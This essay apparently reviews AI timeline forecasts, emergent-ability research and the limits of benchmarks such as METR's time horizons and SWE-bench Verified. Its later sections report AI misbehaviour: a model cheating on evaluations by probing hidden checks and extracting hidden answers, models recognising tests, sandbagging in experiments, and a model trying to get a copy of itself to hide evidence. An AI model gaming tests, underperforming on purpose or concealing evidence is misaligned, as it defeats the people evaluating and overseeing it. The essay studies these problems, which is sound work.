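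The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his forecast more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He describes it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI but falls short of the stricter definition of superintelligence.

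Patel argues that trying out a huge number of ideas, many borrowed from neighbouring fields, is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing any sign that it could ask deep questions or start new fields. That is a serious gap for mathematicians, who care about a proof mostly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mainly care whether a new method trains better models, and they rarely need to know why. Patel also cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

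Many of Patel's readers disagreed. One, who uses AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress he described. Another, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of making AGI is defining a measure that a system can't game, and that Patel had skipped it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel accepts that current models can't learn on the job the way people do and are worse than people at almost everything. He expects narrow progress in AI research to fix this later by producing as much improvement in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

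He answers Wu that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and model-generated text. AI researchers can filter and generate text this way without expert knowledge of other fields, so automated researchers might be able to as well.

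This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI research has no good measures, but it doesn't show that current models can use them. When Owen and Bye gave two models a clear score to improve, neither came close to the method that people had found. That would have to change within a few years for Patel's forecast to be right, and within months for Christiano's.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

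Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives some of the most specific forecasts among the sceptics. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance over the next three years to a software intelligence explosion that continues through many tenfold improvements. He doesn't think the evidence supports high confidence in such an explosion. His median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks the explosion is more likely than not, and that it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

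Even Erdil is not complacent, and both men agreed that a 20% chance is enough to require serious planning. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store for video games, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Davidson's position is between theirs. He thinks METR's report rules out the view, which he has seen some economists endorse, that a shortage of compute would prevent even a twofold speedup. Compute could still become a limit later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

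Leaders of AI companies have been predicting short timelines for longer than any of these people have. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These leaders see new models first, but they also need to raise money, and the job attracts people who expect AI to succeed. The accuracy of their past predictions is a better guide to how seriously to take them than their early access or their possible biases.

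### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Advances they predicted would take six months typically took six to 18 months. The comparison included Todd's own forecasts, some of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

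| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3.1 hours for a model from April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
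| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most forecasters did, so their errors were larger than his. He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in the wrong way, because on a curve of steady progress, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

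Suppose, for example, that a model's odds of solving a problem double every four months, starting from a score of 2%. A year later the score is 14%, and a year after that it is 57%. A forecaster who expects the first year's 12-point gain to repeat will predict only 26% for the second year. Near the top of the scale, the same mistake makes forecasts too high, because the gain falls from 43 points in the second year to 34 in the third and at most nine in the fourth.

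Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

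AI researchers also underestimated progress in simple programming. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code from a specification around 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, which thinks AI could do this by 2024 at the latest and perhaps in 2023. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk made predictions about growth in training compute that have already proved wrong. Their best-known forecast was a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among the AI experts. That forecast can't be scored for a long time, and their errors about compute are only an indirect reason to trust it less.

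In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March she considered that much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. She had two reasons besides METR's headline estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and agents had already built a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

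Cotra's January forecast seems to have been too low, but she may have raised it too far in March. The latest figure, for GPT-6 Astra in November, is about 40 hours. That was the top of the range she thought likely in January, but it is less than half of her March guess. The two numbers come from different task sets, however, and METR may yet publish a much longer horizon for a newer model.

### Misses in the other direction

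Some people in Todd's comparison expected faster progress than actually came, though they are harder to find. Todd himself predicted that the leading AI companies would have yearly revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI were earning about half that in the third quarter. Greenblatt thought there were good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, when the best model's horizon was a little over two.

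Researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about many things. Grace and colleagues repeated 18 of that year's questions about particular tasks, and by 2023 the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. The expected dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later. Respondents' forecasts in the same surveys were decades too late for famous mathematical problems but too early for ordinary jobs, so it is not safe to assume that experts always underestimate AI.

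Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This outcome fits the views of people like Kapoor and colleagues, who expect slow change in the economy, but it fits equally well with the view that AI would progress rapidly and the economy would respond slowly, which is what has happened.

AI 2027, the most detailed of the fast scenarios, overestimated some measures and underestimated others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies reached it in the scenario. AI was also speeding up research less than they had predicted,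 mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a forecast of $18 billion.

Critics had noticed some of this sooner. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called it strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right that no model would reach four hours by then. But Lifland and Kokotajlo later explained that the published curve contained an error. Horizons grew at 66% of the pace on that curve, but at 104% of the pace on the curve from a central run of the model behind it. Readers may reasonably give less than full credit for that second curve, which was published only after the fact.

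Later data raised the overall grade. In July 2026 the authors put the pace at about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from December 2027 to mid-2029, and at 80%, from June 2027 to September 2028. The calculation assumes that one overall percentage applies to every part of the scenario, including parts that have no data yet.

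METR's report then moved AI's speedup of research from one of the slowest measures, relative to the scenario, to the fastest. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speedup has already reached a level that the scenario predicted for five months from now. Nine months earlier, they had graded it as behind schedule. Such a large reversal shows that nobody could measure the speedup well in early 2026, and perhaps nobody can now.

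### How AI 2027's authors changed their minds

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Between the publication of AI 2027 and the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and several of the numbers AI 2027 had predicted were reached late. The table shows the medians for the Automated Coder since then. The last row is inferred from their new forecast for a SAR, because a SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

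| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give several reasons for the April change. METR had released its new task set, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. With a four-month doubling time, that reduction, based on his impression of a single model, is enough to bring the date forward by about six months.

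In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Someone that uncertain should move their median by years when good evidence arrives, and a forecaster who never moved would be more suspect. Newspapers were therefore unfair to treat the lengthening of timelines in late 2025 as a retreat. Others may treat the shortening as panic, which would also be unfair.

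A pattern in the changes would be more worrying. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because if they could, they would already have made it. Lifland has shortened his median three times in a row this year, which could mean that he responds too slowly to fast progress. This is weak evidence, though, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. Kokotajlo is back close to where he started. In April 2025 his median for AGI was 2028, and as of November 2026 he thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027.

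### From short-range accuracy to superintelligence

Someone who has been right about AI for 18 months deserves more trust about the next 18. It is hard to say how much more, because the successes in Todd's comparison are not independent. Faster progress in training models on verifiable tasks raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and probably increased revenue, so a person could get all of these right by guessing in early 2025 that the fast trend would continue.

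The questions also cover a narrow range of abilities. Nobody in the comparison had to predict how well AI would choose research directions or run a project for months, and a SAR would have to do both. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore most useful for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive. It is less useful for predicting a SAR, and even less for superintelligence, which may depend on whether AI research can speed itself up, and there are no past cases of that to learn from.

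Correcting the surveys for their past errors gives very different dates depending on which error is used. In 2022 researchers thought simple programming was five years away, and it took one or two, so their estimate was 2.5 to 5 times too long. Dividing the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023 by that factor gives a date between 2028 and 2033. Their estimate for Millennium-type problems was about 17 times too long, and the same correction would put HLMI in early 2025.

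The correction fails partly because of how people choose the examples. They can calculate how early a milestone came only after AI reaches it, so the average leaves out milestones that are still missing, such as robots that can do an electrician's work. The remaining milestones are the ones AI reached soonest, which makes forecasts look too slow. Some correction towards earlier dates is still justified, because forecasters also underestimated progress on questions they had chosen in advance, but its size is uncertain.

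Whether superhuman AI arrives by a given date will be only limited evidence of which forecaster to trust. Suppose Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a 60% chance and Erdil gives it 20%. If none happens, Erdil will have given that outcome twice the probability Kokotajlo did (80% against 40%), so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour Erdil by only two to one. If one does happen, they should favour Kokotajlo by three to one.

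## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that the next model will be somewhat better than the last. If an ability can be missing from one model and fully present in the next, a good forecasting record is little reason to expect warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this happens, mostly with evidence from models far smaller than today's.

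### Smooth loss, sudden scores

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its "loss" measures how wrong those predictions are on average. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. Loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as companies use more compute, and the curve has held while compute grew more than ten-million-fold.

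Scores on particular tasks don't always follow such a curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published results and called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Their main examples were eight tasks across five families of models. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way, but only at 68 billion parameters.

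Another task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was wrong for the task. Google's PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and about eight times the compute. Someone extrapolating from GPT-3's results would not have predicted PaLM's success.

Factors other than size also mattered. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues also noticed that on six of the emergent tasks, loss was already improving in small models while their scores stayed flat.

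### The scoring critique

That last observation became the basis of the best-known objection, from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

This treats errors as independent, which is not quite true, but it shows how a smooth rise in p can look like a jump in accuracy, especially when L is large.

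"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored. The first test gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and counted the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. With this scoring, performance improved steadily as models got larger, rather than jumping. When the strict scoring was kept but many more problems were used, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance.

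Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct text, and the other gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under a rule that gave credit for the probability the model placed on the right answer. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by requiring the models to classify several images in a row correctly.

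Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many reported jumps resulted from how the tests were scored, and that a score stuck at zero is poor evidence that nothing is improving. They did not conclude that real jumps never happen.

### Twenty steps in a row

The same formula applies to any task whose steps must all succeed. With 20 steps, 90% accuracy per step gives a 12% chance of finishing, 95% gives 36%, and 99% gives 82%. The next table shows how that chance changes as the error rate keeps halving.

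| Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | practically none |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.6% | 88% | 53% |

Someone who tests only the 100-step task will see no successes for several generations. Even when the error rate has fallen to 5% per step, 100 attempts at the task will more likely than not all fail. After the error rate halves twice more, to 1.25%, more than a quarter of attempts succeed.

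This jump is real in practice because some tasks are useful only when completed. A burglar stopped by the last lock gets nothing, and a customer can't use software that nearly runs. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, similarly note that in many practical and policy settings, the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. Scoring with partial credit gives forecasters earlier warning, but the practical effect is just as sudden.

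Real agents can notice mistakes and go back, so their success rates should rise less steeply than in the table. But learning to recover from mistakes could itself produce a large gain on long tasks.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

Some jumps remain when the scoring is gradual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss instead of their size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a similar Chinese exam, performance stayed flat until loss fell below a certain level and then improved. The improvement began at the same loss whether the researchers counted correct answers or measured the probability of the correct answer. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU with a gradual measure.

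A task can also require a strict minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Its author presents this as a strong counterargument to the "mirage" view. The result proves that thresholds exist, but a test that mixed many difficulties could still show gradual progress, because harder versions of the task need more layers.

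Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sides' evidence. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on longer ones. At many sizes, the scores clustered into two groups, one from models that had learned a general method and one from models that had not. As models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually.

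Suppose the chance that a model learns some ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. A company that trains one model of each size has about a one-in-three chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes. It would probably conclude that the third size was the threshold, although no threshold exists.

The two groups remained when scoring was gradual. They also appeared when Zhao and colleagues reset parts of a real language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. Much of the difference between these groups was whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this result is weaker evidence about deeper abilities. The larger version of the model learned the format every time.

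Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also found randomness in timing. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at widely different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

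The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the models, focusing on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. They copied up to 16 attention patterns from a model that had just acquired an ability into the last version saved before it did. The older version could then do the task, so a single missing component had kept its score near zero even though everything else it needed was already there.

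### Predicting an ability before it appears

The most extreme case is called grokking. A small network is trained, for example, to add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It soon memorises all its training examples but fails on new ones. After thousands more training steps with no visible progress, it suddenly gets the new ones right. Researchers who examined such networks found that the general method had been forming inside them before their scores on new examples improved.

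*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the appearance of an ability can be predicted, using 30 small language models with identical settings. The ability was induction, which means noticing that a sequence has occurred before and continuing it in the same way. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks at the previous token. Howe's rule used the formation of that component to predict when induction would follow, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on loss gave only 50 steps of warning.

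Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 out of 10 runs with one new set-up and 9 out of 10 with another. The rule was less reliable in an artificial language where the simpler component was useful for other reasons. There it gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction could never develop, so Howe had to combine it with a second signal.

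The results on grokking, from 466 earlier runs, are more worrying because alarms tuned to avoid false positives under normal training stopped working when the training method changed. A company would most want a warning when it tries a new method, since past experience is least useful then.

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when future generations of models would acquire an ability. They gave small models extra training on a task and found that the jump in performance happened at a lower level of general ability. The more examples they used, the earlier it came. By extrapolating to almost no examples, they could estimate when larger models would acquire the ability without extra training. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with four times as much compute. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a fourfold increase corresponds to about ten months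 of warning.

The method was tested on abilities that larger models were already known to have, and it requires someone to choose the task and collect examples. Howe's method requires knowing which internal component to watch. Neither method can warn of an ability nobody has thought of. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in ability are and can't yet say whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

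### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 many people thought a leading model's abilities had jumped. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did this reliably in a later version of the test, which left out one of the browser's main defences. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

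Anthropic's capabilities index also showed a jump. The company fitted one line to its models' scores up to a chosen point and another to the scores after it. The second line was 1.9 times as steep if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as steep if it came at Opus 4.6. The higher figure rests on two models released two months apart, so an error of one point in either score would change the slope by six points a year. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

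Mythos Preview was a big step for Anthropic, but it put the company only a month or two ahead of the industry's trend. Todd reports an outside estimate, converted from Anthropic's scores, that the model would score about 161 on the public index, and he thinks even that may be slightly high. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 155 in February and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 16 days after Mythos Preview.

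Todd also proposed a test. If the model represented six months of progress in two months, its 80% time horizon should be around six hours. METR's measurement, published in May, was about half that.

A larger model probably explains part of the step. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers who had little help from AI. Its next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend, and Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 had not passed Mythos Preview either. At that point a one-off jump was the best explanation, but the newer internal models in METR's autumn assessment weakened the case for it.

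The evidence on hacking is more divided. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. *How good is Mythos?* pooled a different set of tests and estimated a lead of less than a month. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend line, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

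The choice of tasks may account for much of this disagreement. Epoch's benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can build attacks, which requires it to find a flaw, gain control of the program's memory and then run its own code. A moderate improvement at each stage could turn rare successes into routine ones, as in the twenty-step example. Nobody has published success rates for the separate stages, so this is a guess. But it would explain how a model close to the trend on a broad index could still change what attackers can do.

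### Jumps in the history of technology

In a 2020 study, AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. Across 38 trends, it found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. One was the atomic bomb, which released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. Another was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to hours or less.

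On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, or 1% per decade. The chance is probably lower for a typical technology, because the researchers looked for trends they suspected of containing jumps. But AI has many separate abilities. If 100 of them each had an independent 1% chance per decade, the chance of at least one huge jump would be 63%. Judging by this history, a surprise is therefore more likely in some narrow skill than in general ability.

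A century of progress is also far too high a threshold for AI. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a gain that would take about 2.6 years at the current pace. A single release that made the same gain would shock people, but the historical study would have left it out because it ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress.

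AI's own history is a better guide. In Epoch AI's data, each new record between December 2024 and June 2026 beat the previous one by at most 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress. Frequent releases help keep these jumps small, so a company that stopped releasing models could produce a larger jump.

The pace of improvement has changed more abruptly. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A forecaster who had extended the slower trend would have been 16 points too low within two years, an error five times the size of the largest single step. A new training method that changes the rate of improvement may be a bigger risk to forecasts than one that produces a jump.

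### How superintelligence could still arrive suddenly

Superintelligence requires a wide range of abilities, which makes a jump in all of them at once less likely. If it required 1,000 abilities, and each appeared overnight at a random time within the same five years, about 17 would appear each month, and overall progress would look steady.

That argument fails if many abilities depend on the same missing component. In Baherwani and colleagues' small models, a few attention patterns were enough to produce a skill whose other components were already in place. Today's research agents might also be missing one component. They can do the engineering but rarely abandon a bad approach, and a training method that fixed this could improve their work in many fields at once. No experiment has shown that large models have a single gap like this, and the benchmarks in the broad indexes might barely register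 it.

Long projects could also become possible quickly without any such gap. If an agent's error rate per step halved each time its time horizon doubled, three doublings would cut a 10% error rate to 1.25% and raise the agent's success rate on a twenty-step project from 12% to 78%. At METR's doubling times of 3.6 to 7 months, that would take between 11 and 21 months, or less if AI speeds up the research. People measuring the individual steps would have about a year's notice, much more than if they waited for the first finished projects.

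## How tests can miss a gain in ability

That year of warning depends on someone still being able to measure the steps accurately. In 2026, some of the most widely used AI tests stopped giving usable results, for several reasons.

### Running out of hard tasks

Epoch AI explains that a test can distinguish between two models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. If both score 100%, one may still be far better than the other. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models pass even its hardest items.

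In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Its January task set had more long tasks, but only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page about METR's work. Using this set, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 17 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or nearly ten months of progress at the recent pace.

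Five tasks can't narrow the estimate of a model's horizon much. Suppose a model's odds of success halve with each doubling of task length. A model with a 40-hour horizon would pass 71% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon would pass 86%. On five such tasks, the second model would average less than one more success. If a company had released a model with a horizon two and a half times the previous record, METR's January tasks would probably not have shown the gain.

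SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, became a poor measure of progress for a different reason. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI then examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

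That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models were already within three points of this ceiling, so they could have become much better at fixing bugs with little change in their scores. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, slightly above the ceiling, so even a model as good as the one in the scenario might have fallen short of the prediction. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February and urged other developers to do the same.

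### When a model cheats

METR had trouble testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden checks tested. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

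The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

None of these figures is right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting these runs as failures assumes that it never could, and counting them as successes treats finding a bug in a test as equal to days or weeks of skilled work. Leaving them out would be fair if Sol cheated at random, but a model is probably most likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard, so the remaining runs would include too many easy tasks. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of the most informative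 long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, nearly six working years.

As a made-up example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated tasks count as failures, 67% if they are left out and 80% if they count as successes. Its honest success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and only new runs with the loopholes closed would narrow that range. If the testers also missed some cheating, even 40% would be too high. According to Metavert, METR found in the spring that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate when staff reviewed them.

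METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This was probably correct. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newer tasks, which makes 270 hours for Sol hard to believe. But a judgement based partly on the trend is least reliable when a model has departed from it, which is when people would most want a warning.

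### Tools, prompts and computing time

The result of a test also depends on elicitation, the effort, tools and computing time that testers use to get the best performance from a model. In January, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and ran five models on the same tasks with both. METR reported that GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 minutes with Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 minutes with Inspect. Across tasks, both models scored significantly higher with Vivaria. On the enlarged task set, however, the choice of software made almost no difference to the three models METR compared. A routine change of tools therefore seems to change a horizon by less than a factor of two.

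Letting a model use more computing time can raise its score more than replacing it with a newer model. R&D World reports that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 on a benchmark, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 when working alone. Sol scored 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several agents, a gain nearly four times as large as the gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

Developers can spend much more than this. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem did up to 880,000 hours of work. At an illustrative price of $1 an hour, that would cost up to $880,000, nearly 300 times the $3,000 of model use that Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agents for each paper. Epoch AI estimates that prices are falling rapidly, but even at those rates, a tester with $3,000 would have to wait ten months to two and a half years to repeat such a run.

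Money isn't always the constraint, since the agents in that experiment left more than half of their budget unspent. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access and information. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR assessed it mainly from one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and from what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. One task can be enough to show that a model has improved but provides only weak evidence about what it can't do.

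### Models that recognise a test

A model could also score below its real ability because it has recognised the test. Experiments in 2025 showed that leading models can tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not perfectly. Some models mention being tested in their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. How often they do so varies widely between models and tests. Staged safety scenarios, which tend to look artificial, seem to prompt such mentions most. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

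A model that recognises a test does not necessarily sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on it. Researchers have also observed sandbagging, but mostly in experiments that gave the model a reason to do it, such as a document stating that a model that scored too high would not be released. Even then, some models did their best. Nobody knows how much sandbagging affects ordinary tests of skill. Sol's cheating suggests that it was not sandbagging on METR's tasks, since cheating raises scores.

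A little sandbagging would barely change the measured trend. If a model deliberately failed one in ten of the tasks it could do, METR's method would underestimate its time horizon by roughly 20%, or one or two months of progress. Selective sandbagging would be more serious. A model that did its best at programming but not at designing experiments would make the "chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues describe look wider than it is. No evidence suggests that this has happened, and the faults in the agents' research papers look much more like a lack of ability than deliberate failure.

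One way to catch sandbagging is to read the model's chain of thought. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and credited OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

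Another way to find an ability that a test missed is to train the model briefly on the task. In experiments where researchers had hidden an ability on purpose, this usually brought it back. But testers who can only send requests to a model can't retrain it.

### The cost of longer tests

METR can postpone saturation by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive to make. Many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000 to make, and each of its questions takes an expert far less than a day to answer.

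Suppose METR wanted 20 new tasks that each take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and paid three specialists $100 an hour each to do every task. The wages would come to $960,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Twenty two-month tasks would cost twice as much. The real cost would be higher, because people fail long tasks and METR times only the successful attempts.

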